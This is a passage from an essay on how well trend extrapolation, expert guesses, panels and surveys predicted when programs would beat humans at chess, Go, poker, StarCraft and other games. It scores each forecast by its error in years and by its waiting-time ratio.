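Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, used the same method in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He observed that programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best humans were hardly improving, and predicted 1998. His signed error is +1 year and his waiting-time ratio is 7/8, or about 0.9, one of the best results for any chess forecast.

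Kurzweil's forecast came out in the same year as the Deep Thought team's, which was for 1992. The team's own machine is a good test of the two methods. Deep Thought trailed Kasparov by about 300 points in 1990. At a gain of 40 to 50 points a year, programs would close that gap in six to seven and a half years, between 1996 and 1998. They actually went from 300 points behind to 58 ahead in seven years, a gain of 51 points a year, which is almost exactly Grace's long-run average. The 1997 figure rests on only six games, so the close agreement is partly luck. But the curve had an advantage over the team's calculation because the historical slope already included whatever delays earlier programmers had met, while the team's plan left no time for any.

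Chess suited the method because progress was unusually even. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, measures a sudden jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018 in the list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, and one notable jump of four years, in 2008. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what appears to be the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years. The group says it uses judgement to decide how to extend the earlier trend, so small differences like this are to be expected.

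Part of that jump came from faster computers. Grace found that the Swedish association had moved to them just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, which is 2.4 years of progress at 50 points a year. Another list, run by the Chess Engine Grand Tournament, has the opposite problem. Its top programs all lost around 200 points at the start of 2012, although the software of 2011 was still available. Grace suspected a change in the rating method. If so, a forecaster who fitted a line through that drop would have mistaken the change for a loss of four years of progress.

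### Zen's climb and the distance to the top

Go had no international rating list on which programs and professionals both appeared, but from 2009 it had the next best thing. The program Zen played people on the KGS Go server, which ranked it by the same rules as everyone else. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post by a strong amateur, lists its ranks as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. The least-squares line through these four points is

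rank = 1.3 + 1.3 × (year − 2009),

so Zen was gaining 1.3 dan a year.

To find when the line reaches champion strength, we need a top professional's strength on the same scale. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) assumes that a 1-dan professional equals an amateur of 6⅓ dan and that each professional grade is worth a third of a stone, so a 9-dan professional equals an amateur 9 dan. The line reaches 9 after (9 − 1.3)/1.3 = 5.9 years, near the end of 2014. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so the forecast is about 1.3 years too early. Measured from the start of 2012, the waiting-time ratio is 1.4, the same as Levy's.

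However, KGS ranks may have been too generous. Readers of the blog post argued that a KGS 5 dan was only about a European 3 dan, and its author came to agree. If that two-grade difference holds at every level, a top professional would be 11 dan on KGS, although the server has no such rank. The line reaches 11 dan in mid-2016, a few months after the match.

Handicap games offer a separate check. In March 2012, according to computer-go.info, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap. With the same handicap, it lost to other 9-dan professionals in 2013 and 2014. The site's conversion of four stones to 3½ grades puts Zen at about 5½ dan, close to its KGS rank. This favors the unadjusted scale, though three games are too few to be conclusive.

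Zen then nearly stopped improving. *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012), a forum discussion revived in 2016, reports that one version of Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012. No program publicly reached 7 dan on KGS until January 2016. Entering 6 dan for each year from 2013 to 2015 gives the following dates.

| Years in the fit | Gain per year | Reaches 9 dan | Reaches 11 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
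| 2009–2012 | 1.30 dan | Late 2014 | Mid-2016 |
| 2009–2015 | 0.82 dan | Mid-2017 | Start of 2020 |
| 2012–2015 | 0.30 dan | Spring 2024 | Start of 2031 |
| 2013–2015 | 0 | Never | Never |

Adding the three slow years to the fit makes the forecast date for 9-dan play more than two and a half years later, changing it from too early to too late. The two errors are about the same size in years, but the second is larger relative to the time being forecast. At the start of 2015, the second forecast implied a wait of 2.6 years, but the actual wait was 1.2 years, a ratio of actual to forecast wait of 0.5. A forecaster who used only the most recent years would have missed by eight years or more.

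The distance to the champion is uncertain too. Professional grades don't distinguish an ordinary 9-dan from the best player in the world, who may be a stone stronger. That extra stone adds nine months to the forecast if Zen gains 1.3 dan a year, but more than three years if it gains 0.3.

The shape of the curve matters even more. Zen gained two grades in the first year and one in each of the next two, so a parabola fits the four points of 2009–2012 better than a line. The parabola peaks at about 5¼ dan early in 2013 and then falls, so it never reaches 6 dan, a level Zen passed in March 2012. With so few points, fitting the past more closely did not make a forecast more reliable, and a straight line was the safer choice.

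### What people forecast from the Go trend

Hiroshi Yamashita, the programmer of the Go program Aya, extended the trend in 2011 and expected programs to overtake the best humans in four years. His forecast of 2015 has a signed error of −1 year and a waiting-time ratio of 5/4. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used a rate of about one dan a year and suggested that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, which is eight years too late.

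Bostrom's rate of improvement was reasonable. Grace, using ratings up to 2013, had also found that Zen gained close to one dan a year. But Bostrom's ten-year forecast implied a gap of ten grades, which was too large. On computer-go.info's scale, a 6-dan program is only three grades below a 9-dan professional, or five with the two-grade correction for KGS. A forecaster who applied Bostrom's rate to these gaps would have predicted 2017 or 2019.

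Forecasts over shorter periods weren't necessarily easier. When Zen reached 6 dan, yoyoma asked forum members how long a program would take to hold 7 dan consistently. Of 27 voters, 22 chose an answer within two years. It took three years and ten months, and nobody had picked the three-to-five-year option. One participant assumed steady improvement and expected a slow-playing version of Zen to be 7 dan by September 2012. The waiting-time ratio for that forecast is nearly 8. Others suspected progress would get harder at higher levels or need another breakthrough, and they were right about the next four years.

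Go enthusiasts did not always extrapolate the trend all the way to superhuman play, either. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, an earlier thread on the same forum, one member noted that Zen had been only 1 dan about two years before and called the progress stunning, but guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. At that pace, a program would have surpassed humans in two or three years.

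A much longer window gives a surprisingly good result. At the end of 1997, HandTalk took an 11-stone handicap against each of three trainee professionals and beat two of them. The graph page at computer-go.info puts this level at about 6 kyu, 14 stones below a 9-dan professional. Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades. At that rate, programs would have closed the gap by the end of 2011, an error of −4 years and a ratio of 1.3. Grace's average includes years after 1997, so this isn't a fair test of what someone could have forecast then. But the prize matches of the 1990s alone show an improvement of slightly under a stone a year, which would have put the date closer to 2016.

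Those prize matches also show the danger of fitting a trend to a short period. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not fall at all over another three years. Progress was then slow until Monte Carlo tree search and rapid after it. Over two decades, the fast and slow periods roughly averaged out.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, repeated his claim that AlphaGo's victory came a decade earlier than experts expected. Whether AlphaGo was also a decade ahead of the trend in playing strength depends heavily on which trend one uses.

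AlphaGo was a large jump over the programs of its day. In DeepMind's tests, which yoyoma quoted after the announcement, it won 494 of 495 even games against Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi. When it gave its opponents a four-stone handicap, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. DeepMind probably ran those programs on weaker hardware than they used on KGS, and yoyoma guessed that they were playing at about 5 dan. This suggests that AlphaGo was around KGS 9 dan, three grades above the best public program of 2015.

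By AI Impacts' measure, three grades equal about three years of progress at Grace's long-run rate of one stone a year, a little over two years at Zen's 2009–2012 pace, and ten years at its 2012–2015 pace. If a top professional is 11 dan on KGS, the jump to Lee Sedol's level was five grades, or between four and seventeen years of progress. Getting an estimate of a decade requires using Zen's 2012–2015 pace as the baseline or assuming a much larger distance to the top, as Bostrom did.

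AI Impacts itself left the case open. Its list of research projects, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, describes recent Go AI as a "particularly important" possible jump to examine after adjusting for hardware. The write-up, which covers several historical cases, also shows how much the choice of curve matters. The 1931 record for circling the Earth by plane was 11 years ahead of the earlier trend in travel time, but 40.5 years ahead of the trend in the logarithm of travel time.

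The adjustment for hardware could be large. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors plus graphics chips against Fan Hui, while Zen reached 7 dan on a server with 24 processor cores. One participant in yoyoma's discussion thought that ten times as much computing power might make a program like Zen a stone or two stronger. If we ignore the graphics chips, AlphaGo had about 50 times as much, which would add 1.7 to 3.4 stones. That could explain more than half of a three-grade jump, and perhaps all of it. The lower figure is more likely, because in Grace's data each doubling of computing power added less strength than the one before.

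But Zen's later progress points to a change of technique. It reached 7 dan the day after DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, and Nihon Ki-in's *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chi Hun vs DeepZenGo* (2016) says that Zen, now using deep learning, was ranked 9 dan on KGS by September. It gained those last two grades in eight months, after taking almost four years to gain the one before. That November it ran on a single machine with 44 processor cores and four graphics cards, and won one of three even games against the 9-dan professional Cho Chikun. This was far less hardware than AlphaGo had used, so computing power can't explain most of the jump.

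Zen's developers could learn from AlphaGo's published methods, so we can't tell when programs would have reached this level without DeepMind, but it probably would have taken less than another decade. According to computer-go.info, Go programmers had begun to consider deep neural networks late in 2014, more than a year before the Lee Sedol match. A forecaster who knew this in 2015 had good reason to give less weight to the years of slow progress.

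The effort going into Go programs had also changed. Grace's 2013 survey found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most of them. DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people to AlphaGo and gave them Google's computers. A curve fitted to the earlier programs showed how fast hobbyists and small teams improved them, but more data from those years would not have shown that a large company was about to start working on Go.

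The break looks smaller over a longer period. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. It also dates superhuman play to 2017 instead of 2016. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that a new version of AlphaGo had won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Grace reasoned that if the earlier version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would win more than half. Her conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that results between two programs carry over to games against a human.

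The line fitted to Zen's ranks from 2009 to 2015 predicts her date almost exactly, but it is more than a year late if the milestone is dated to March 2016. AlphaGo therefore broke the recent trend by enough to matter to anyone planning a year or two ahead. The evidence that it was ten years ahead of the trend is much weaker.

### Poker and StarCraft

Go programs lost to professionals for decades, but forecasters could measure how far behind they were because handicap stones made otherwise hopeless games close. Poker and StarCraft had no established handicap, and programs for these games rarely entered serious human competition. Poker players also have no common rating. They measure results in winnings per hand, which depend on the opponents and heavily on luck.

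The nearest substitute in poker was the size of the game that researchers could solve. In 2003 Darse Billings and colleagues at the University of Alberta reduced two-player limit hold'em, which has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states, to simplified models with about 10⁷ states each. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues, also at Alberta, solved simplified versions with up to 10¹² states. The size had grown by five powers of ten in four years, or 1.25 a year. The full game was another 5.5 powers of ten larger, so extending the line gives a solution 4.4 years later, in 2011. The Alberta team essentially solved limit hold'em in January 2015, so the signed error is −4 years and the waiting-time ratio is 1.8.

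A line through only two points is weak evidence, and the simplified games were not exactly the same problem on a smaller scale. Still, the line was a much better guide than Koller and Pfeffer's pessimism in 1997.

Like a hardware estimate, this line could not predict when a program would beat professionals. The error is greatest for two-player no-limit poker, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. At a rate of 1.25 powers of ten a year, researchers would solve it around 2125, but the program Libratus beat four professionals in January 2017.

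Poker programmers also held annual competitions between their programs from 2006. A program's score depended on which other programs entered, so a forecaster could extrapolate from the results to predict that next year's programs would beat this year's, but not when programs would beat people.

StarCraft had the same problem. From 2010, programmers ran contests between bots in the original game, not StarCraft II, and could rate the bots against each other. To connect those ratings to the human scale, a forecaster needed bots that sometimes beat strong players. In 2017 the professional Song Byung-gu played four bots and won every game. The Elo formula converts a score of zero into an infinite rating gap, and Regan notes that rating systems need special patches for such cases. A forecaster could tell from this result that the bots were much weaker than Song, but not whether they were 600 points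 behind or 2,000. If the bots gained 100 points a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would close the first gap in 2023 and the second in 2037. AlphaStar, which had never played in the bot contests, beat two professionals at StarCraft II in December 2018.

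## Expert judgement, from single guesses to a panel on many games

A forecaster can ask an expert even when nobody can place a game's programs on the human scale, as in StarCraft. Expert judgement needs no chip speeds or rating lists, so people can use it for any game, but the expert gives no calculation that others could repeat. Many experts did give reasons for their dates, which help explain the errors.

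### Guesses at a chess tournament

In 1981, sixteen programs competed in the North American Computer Chess Championship in Los Angeles. Craig Stinson covered the event for the magazine *Softline* and reported several people's guesses about when a program could become world champion. His article came out in January 1982, so later accounts date the guesses to that year. The table counts from 1981 because Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1981* dates the tournament to 8–11 November 1981.

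| Forecaster | Role | Forecast | Signed error | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe Newborn | Organizer, author of the program Ostrich | Within 5 years (1986) | −11 years | 3.2 |
| Michael Valvo | Tournament director, International Master | 10 years (1991) | −6 years | 1.6 |
| Dan and Kathe Spracklen | Authors of the home-computer program Sargon | 15 years (1996) | −1 year | 1.1 |
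| Most common view | | Around 2000 | +3 years | 0.8 |
| Ken Thompson | Co-author of Belle, the winning program | More than 20 years (after 2001) | More than +4 years | Below 0.8 |
| Others | | Never | Infinite | 0 |

The Spracklens' forecast would be exactly right if counted from 1982. Their answer of 1996 is also the median of the five individual answers, with "never" ranked last. But Stinson may have picked these answers to show the range of opinion, so the common forecast of around 2000 is better evidence of what the group expected.

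Thompson's program, Belle, won the tournament with 3½ points out of 4, but his guess was probably about as far off as Newborn's. A Usenet post from two weeks later, mclure (1981), in *John McCarthy and computer chess*, gives Thompson's estimate as 25 to 30 years, or 2006 to 2011, for a signed error of +9 to +14 years.

According to the post, Thompson was pessimistic because Belle and its rival Cray Blitz searched seven or eight plies ahead and were still barely masters. He thought brute-force search might have "hit a brick wall". mclure guessed 25 to 40 years and expected the eventual champion to need a database of tens or hundreds of thousands of chess patterns. An expert quoted in the Star Tribune in the early 1980s similarly argued that someone who can run a mile in four minutes can't necessarily run it in two.

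Thompson's own self-play matches the following year showed no sign that gains from faster search were levelling off. The Spracklens, whose guess was the most accurate, credited faster search with 90% of recent progress. Nobody at the tournament had good evidence on whether those gains would continue, and a forecaster's view on this could easily shift the predicted date by a decade.

Experts also revised their forecasts, sometimes making them less accurate. Soon after winning his ten-year bet, David Levy wrote in The Spectator (1978) that a program might well be champion "within a decade or two". That range, 1988 to 1998, includes both the right year and the date from his 1986 graph. But in 1989, the year Deep Thought beat him, he guessed 2014, which was 17 years too late. Others expected a computer champion sooner because of Deep Thought's results. In COMPUTE! (1990), Jim Adams of the Association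 for Computing Machinery predicted one within four years, which was three years too early.

### Kasparov's denials

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, Garry Kasparov answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would be able to defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a tournament in Long Beach, California. Kasparov's answer implied a date of 2000 at the earliest, so the signed error is at least +12 years and the ratio of actual to forecast wait is at most 0.07.

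Deep Thought also won five other games and tied for first place, so that one win is less likely to have been an accident. According to Hsu and colleagues, by the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters.

Kasparov's main mistake was to underestimate how strong chess computers already were. ChipTest, Deep Thought's predecessor, had won every game at the 1987 North American championship while searching at least 400,000 positions per second. Cray Blitz, the reigning computer world champion, searched 100,000. Someone who knew these figures could still have doubted that a machine would beat a grandmaster within the year, but had little reason to rule it out for the next twelve years.

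He then raised the limit. An interviewer in 1989 pointed out that two leading grandmasters, Larsen and Lajos Portisch, had now lost to computers, and asked whether a computer would ever be world champion. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Kasparov answered, in Winter's translation in *Chess and Computers*. He argued that no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination, and asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel or poetry. His argument holds only if a machine needs the same abilities as a human champion to win, and Deep Blue beat him eight years later without being able to write poetry.

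Soviet grandmasters had disagreed about the same assumption much earlier, when three of them discussed on Moscow television in 1963 whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Vasily Smyslov compared chess with music and said that a machine could not play it better than a man. Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years scientists could design a machine able to compete with masters and even grandmasters. If Long Beach is the milestone, his error is +10 years and his ratio is 25/35, or 0.7.

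The third, David Bronstein, expected separate championships for men and machines by 2000. He was right, because programs had their own world championship well before then and could not enter the human one. His prediction was about how people would organize the competition, so he did not need to know how strong the machines would become. Smyslov eventually changed his mind. Winter quotes him as saying in 2004 that "the computer can outdo anyone now," after a computer had found one mistake after another in a game he had counted among his best.

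### Hyatt and the isolated passed pawn

Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote the chess program Cray Blitz, knew computer chess far better than Kasparov did. In 1989 he guessed that a program would beat the champion in 2000, an error of +3 years. In March 1993, another participant in the Usenet discussion collected by Phelps and Whitley asked whether he had changed his mind, and Hyatt replied that he now suspected it would happen between 2010 and 2020.

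His reason was a problem he had been puzzling over for a couple of years. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn that can stop it from reaching the end of the board and becoming a queen. If it is also isolated, no friendly pawn can protect it, so the pieces must. Such a pawn wins some games outright and loses others. To tell which, a player must judge how long each side needs to bring its pieces to the pawn and what else it would have to give up. Hyatt could usually see the answer himself, but his program couldn't search deeply enough to find it. Two weeks earlier, Cray Blitz had created a passed pawn from a solid position and rated its chances highly. It then became so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw.

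He saw this as one example of a general weakness, that programs applied useful rules in the wrong situations. One program kept a rook on the seventh rank, usually a strong post, when there were no pawns there to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere. Hyatt thought that with such knowledge Deep Blue could beat masters and perhaps International Masters, but could beat Kasparov only by crushing him tactically.

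The revision made his forecast less accurate. Its signed error is +13 to +23 years, and its waiting-time ratio is between 0.15 and 0.24, compared with 0.73 for his 1989 guess. He described the problem accurately but overestimated how much of it a program had to solve. Deep Blue's team added many features to its evaluation function after the 1996 match, and these, combined with deep search, were enough without a general way to judge every pawn.

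Hyatt also had the information to make a much better forecast. Two days later he wrote that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs. Programs had long gained about 50 points a year, and at that rate they would close the gap in four to six years, between 1997 and 1999. By concentrating on an unsolved problem, he overlooked how steadily programs had improved while many such problems remained unsolved.

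Other people in the discussion gave dates from 1993 to 2020, and several distinguished between winning one game and winning a match. Don Wedding predicted 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match, and Roy Eassa predicted 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin also chose 1996 for a game, but "never" for a match, because he thought no champion would agree to one after a computer had shown it could win. Another participant, Abhay Thorat, thought the champion would play for lots of money. Wedding, Eassa and Rubin all expected a gap of at least ten years between the two milestones, but Deep Blue won its first game in February 1996 and its match fifteen months later.

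### A hundred years, then ten

Two months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Taking 2097 as the predicted date gives a signed error of +81 years and a waiting-time ratio of 19/100, or 0.19.

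Hut's evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. This was a fair description of the programs of 1997, but it gave little indication of how fast they were improving. HandTalk, one of the best, was about 14 stones below a top professional at the end of that year. Closing that gap in a hundred years would mean gaining one stone every seven years, but programs had been gaining roughly one stone a year.

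The article also gave technical reasons for pessimism. Even with pruning, looking 14 moves ahead in Go would mean considering about ten thousand trillion positions, which would take a machine as fast as Deep Blue a year and a half. Doing this in three minutes would require a computer about 260,000 times as fast, or 18 doublings in speed. At one doubling every two years, that would take 36 years, until 2033, so even the article's own example of an impossible search did not support a wait of a century.

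Programmers also didn't know how to evaluate the positions at the end of the search, so more speed alone would not have been enough. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs and gave it about 1,100 patterns by hand, called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless" for Go. Expert players recognize at a glance which groups of stones are safe, but programmers could not write down how they do it. This diagnosis was largely correct. AlphaGo succeeded partly because its neural networks learned to judge positions from examples, so its programmers didn't have to describe that skill. But identifying the obstacle did not tell the experts how long it would last.

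By the 2010s, the usual guess had shrunk to ten years. A member of a Go forum gave that figure in about 2011, and Nick Bostrom suggested about a decade in 2014. Hassabis's remark that AlphaGo came ten years earlier than many had predicted suggests that others still held this view shortly before the match. The same answer became less accurate each time someone gave it:

| When the forecaster says "ten years" | Forecast year | Signed error | Waiting-time ratio |
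|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2021 | +5 years | 0.5 |
| 2014 | 2024 | +8 years | 0.2 |
| 2015 | 2025 | +9 years | 0.1 |

These guesses came from different people, so they don't show that any one expert ignored new evidence. Ten years is also a convenient round number for "not soon, though I expect to see it". All the individual dates from the 1981 tournament were multiples of five years. An expert who means "somewhere between five and twenty years" may say ten, and a reader can't tell whether that expert would be surprised if the milestone came in two.

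### Forecasts with probabilities

Dated forecasts by individual experts are harder to find for checkers, poker and StarCraft. Koller and Pfeffer doubted that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker, but they gave no year. For checkers, the best example comes from a panel that covered many games. For StarCraft, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a forecast with both a deadline and a probability.

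In January 2017, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He thought existing learning methods, more hardware and more researchers might be enough, but that larger breakthroughs might be needed. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) wrote that it was too soon to resolve the question and that he had since turned it into a bet.

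AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018, so on a plain reading the event happened in the last month allowed. A stricter judge could object that the matches were played under restricted conditions, or that DeepMind did not announce them until January 2019. Brundage's wording did not settle either point, and he had said himself that such a match could take many forms.

The dispute doesn't affect his Brier score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, which is no better than a coin toss. But the forecast was very accurate as a prediction of the date, because a deadline with a 50% chance is the forecaster's median date, and AlphaStar won within a month of it. A single probability isn't enough to show whether the forecaster had real insight.

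His forecast for the Lee Sedol match is slightly more informative. On 1 March 2016, eight days before the first game, he gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, which scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12. He was also 90% confident that the winner would win 4–1 or 5–0, which scores 0.01. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, so he had far better evidence than the people who said "ten years" in 2014. But in January 2015 he had written, based on an early neural-network result from late 2014, that DeepMind would probably make big progress on Go within two years.

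Brundage's review is most useful for comparing ways of making judgements, because he made a dozen forecasts for 2017 and scored them all. He reported an average Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than forecasting 50% every time. His calculation appears to include a sub-forecast that he had decided to leave out, and the average of the other eleven is 0.21.

Three of these forecasts, made by extending trends on a graph, gave ranges for the average and median scores that learning programs would reach across about fifty Atari games. All three were right, with an average Brier score of 0.12. The other eight forecasts averaged just under 0.25. Four of them were wrong, and each overestimated progress. One gave a 60% chance that a top-three program at the annual StarCraft competition would use deep learning, but the best program using it came fourth.

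Brundage thought he had relied too much on a few optimistic experts and on how fashionable a research area was. However, the success of the trend forecasts depends on whether one counts a system that reached a median score of 434% of the human level but used much more computing power than earlier ones. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who checked the results, believed that with equal computing power none of the three forecasts would have come true. They would then have scored 0.45, worse than the guesses.

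### The 1990 panel

In 1990, Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg forecast the level that programs would reach by 2000 in each of sixteen games. *Games solved*, a set of lecture slides by Tsan-sheng Hsu (2013), who is not the Hsu of Deep Blue, reproduces their table and defines its levels. "Over champion" means definitely stronger than the best human, "world champion" means equal to the best human, and "grand master" means able to beat most human players.

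A modest program could meet the last definition, so the scores below use the stricter standard that the title suggests, the level of a strong professional.

| Game | Level forecast for 2000 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-four | Solved | Solution in 1988 | Already true |
| Qubic (noughts and crosses on a 4×4×4 board) | Solved | Solution in 1980 | Already true |
| Nine men's morris | Solved | Solution by 1995 | Right |
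| Go-moku (five in a row) | Solved | Solution by 1995 | Right |
| Awari (an African sowing game) | Solved | Solution in 2002 | Two years too early |
| Checkers | Over champion | Chinook takes the title in 1994 | Right |
| Renju (a stricter form of go-moku) | Over champion | Solution in 2000 | Right, or too cautious |
| Othello | Over champion | Logistello beats the champion 6–0 in 1997 | Right |
| Scrabble | Over champion | No decisive match | Unsettled |
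| Backgammon | Over champion | No decisive match | Unsettled |
| Chess | World champion | Deep Blue beats Kasparov in 1997 | Right |
| Draughts (10×10 board) | World champion | No decisive match | Unsettled |
| Go (9×9 board) | Grandmaster | A program still loses 2–1 to a professional in 2009 | Too early |
| Chinese chess | Grandmaster | Professional 7-dan level in 2007 | Probably too early |
| Bridge | Grandmaster | A later panel sets the same target for 2010 | Too early |
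| Go (19×19 board) | Amateur | About 6 kyu in 1997 | Right |

Fourteen of the sixteen forecasts were about events that had not yet happened. Seven of these were right, four were too early, and three have no clear result. Scrabble and backgammon are hard to judge because luck plays such a large part that a short match is weak evidence. Bridge would also count as a miss at champion level, because its programs had not reached even the lower target.

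The panel's forecasts were most accurate for games in which programs already played nearly as well as the best humans. In checkers, for example, Schaeffer recounts that Chinook came second to Marion Tinsley in the 1990 US Open. The panel did worst on the three games in which it expected programs to reach grandmaster level. Programs lacked a good way to evaluate positions on the small Go board until Monte Carlo tree search arrived, and in bridge they had to deal with hidden cards. More speed helped less with these problems than it did in chess.

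One panelist, Allis, helped make the forecasts come true by later solving go-moku. He had already solved Connect-four, independently of another programmer. He could judge better than most people whether a solution was within reach, and he could then work on it himself. This is a good reason to consult such an expert, but it means the panel's success would be hard to repeat with people who only observe the field.

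Solving Awari, the nearest miss, depended on how many positions a computer could list and store. Tsan-sheng Hsu puts the practical limit at about 10¹¹ positions in 1994 and 10¹³ in 2007. Awari has about 9 × 10¹¹ positions, and interpolating between those limits on a logarithmic scale gives 2000, the year the panel forecast. The game was solved in 2002, which took 144 processors working together.

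### The panel for 2010

In 2000, van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck repeated the exercise for 2010, with fifteen games.

| Game | Level forecast for 2010 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | Solved | Solution in 2002 | Right |
| Checkers | Solved | Solution in 2007 | Right |
| Othello | Solved | Solution in 2023 | 13 years too early |
| Chess | Over champion | Deep Fritz beats the champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006 | Right |
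| Draughts (10×10), Scrabble, backgammon, Lines of Action | Over champion | No decisive match | Unsettled |
| Go (9×9) | World champion | A program loses 2–1 to a professional in 2009 | Probably too early |
| Chinese chess | World champion | Professional 7-dan level in 2007 | Probably too early |
| Hex, Amazons | World champion | No decisive match | Unsettled |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Grandmaster | A program beats a women's professional in 2010 | About right |
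| Bridge | Grandmaster | No decisive match | Unsettled |
| Go (19×19) | Amateur | At least amateur 1 dan in 2010 | Right |

Five forecasts were right or nearly right, three were too early, and seven are unsettled. Many of the seven are unsettled because the games have few strong human players or few matches between people and programs.

The panel's clearest miss was Othello, which it expected to be solved by 2010, along with checkers. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, dates the solution of the standard 8×8 game to 2023, sixteen years after checkers. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, ten million times as many as checkers (about 10²¹). In checkers, captures remove pieces, so a program can build a database of late positions with few pieces and search forwards until it reaches them. Othello players keep adding discs until the board is full, so the late positions don't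 form a manageably small set.

Hiroki Takizawa eventually solved Othello by making a better choice of which positions to search. The program estimated the values of the positions with 50 empty squares and selected 2,587 whose results would be enough to prove a draw. It then searched from these to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which an existing Othello program solved on three supercomputers. The whole proof visited about 10¹⁸ positions, out of 10²⁸ in the game. The panel could have known the size of the game in 2000, but it could not have known how little of the game a proof would need to search.

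In both tables, every clear miss was a forecast that was too early. The panelists studied and built game programs, and they may have overestimated how easily their methods would carry over to new games. Renju was the only game in which programs clearly exceeded the forecast.

### Why a level can be easier to forecast than a date

The panel's record looks much better than the record of dates for chess, but part of the difference comes from the question, which gives the same credit to forecasts that differ by more than a decade. The 1990 panel said that programs would match the chess champion by 2000, and that forecast would have been right if Deep Blue had won in any year of the decade. The dates from the Deep Thought team (1992), Adams and Levy's graph (1994) and Kurzweil (1998) would all have counted as correct answers to the same question. So would Newborn's 1981 forecast, which was eleven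 years too early.

Dates are also harder to forecast than levels for a mathematical reason. To forecast a level, you multiply the rate of progress by a fixed number of years. To forecast a date, you divide the remaining distance by the rate, so a small error in the rate changes the answer a lot when progress is slow. At the start of 2015, the Go program Zen was at 6 dan, three grades below a 9-dan professional on the unadjusted scale. If it gained 0.3 grades a year, it would be at 6.3 dan after one year and reach 9-dan strength after ten. If it gained 1.3 grades a year, it would be at 7.3 dan after one year and reach 9-dan strength after 2.3. The two forecasts of its level after a year differ by one grade, while the two forecasts of when it reaches 9-dan strength differ by almost eight years.

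The date of a milestone also depends on more than playing strength. Someone has to build the machine, a champion has to agree to play, and the program has to win the match. Deep Blue lost in 1996 and won in 1997, and a small change in either match could have changed the date. A panel that forecasts only the general level doesn't need to predict any of this.

The panels' forecasts were imprecise, however, because each category covered a wide range of playing strength. The panels predicted that programs would play full-board Go at amateur level in both 2000 and 2010, and they were right both times. Between those years, the best programs improved by six grades or more, from about 6 kyu to at least 1 dan, but remained in the amateur category. Readers could have learned from the second table that Go programs would not challenge professionals by 2010, but not that one would beat Lee Sedol six years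 later.

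## Surveys of practitioners

The panels of 1990 and 2000 had three members each, so one person's optimism could noticeably change the result. A practitioner survey reduces this risk by combining many people's answers, usually by taking the mean or median.

Pooling removes only part of the error. Suppose each forecaster's error has a part *b* that everyone shares, plus an individual part that varies independently from person to person with a standard deviation of *s*. The typical error of the mean of *n* forecasts is then

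typical error = √(b² + s²/n).

With *b* = 5 years and *s* = 10 years, a single forecaster typically misses by 11.2 years, and the mean of 43 forecasters misses by 5.2. Asking another thousand people lowers this only to 5.0, because averaging cancels individual errors but not the error that forecasters share. Practitioners are likely to share errors because they read the same papers, watch the same programs and are unaware of the same secret projects.

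### Chess experts in Edmonton, 1989

The 1989 World Computer Chess Championship drew 24 teams from nine countries to Edmonton, Canada, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Forty-three computer scientists and strong players who attended estimated when a program would defeat the world champion, and David Levy and Monroe Newborn's book *How Computers Play Chess* (1991) lists their estimates. Jay Whitley summarized them in the Usenet discussion that Phelps and Whitley collected. The mean was 2005, and Whitley judged the median to be about 2000.

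| Forecast from 1989 | Year | Signed error | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | −3 years | 1.6 |
| Larry Kaufmann | 1995 | −2 years | 1.3 |
| Robert Hyatt | 2000 | +3 years | 0.7 |
| Median of the group | About 2000 | +3 years | 0.7 |
| Mean of the dates | 2005 | +8 years | 0.5 |
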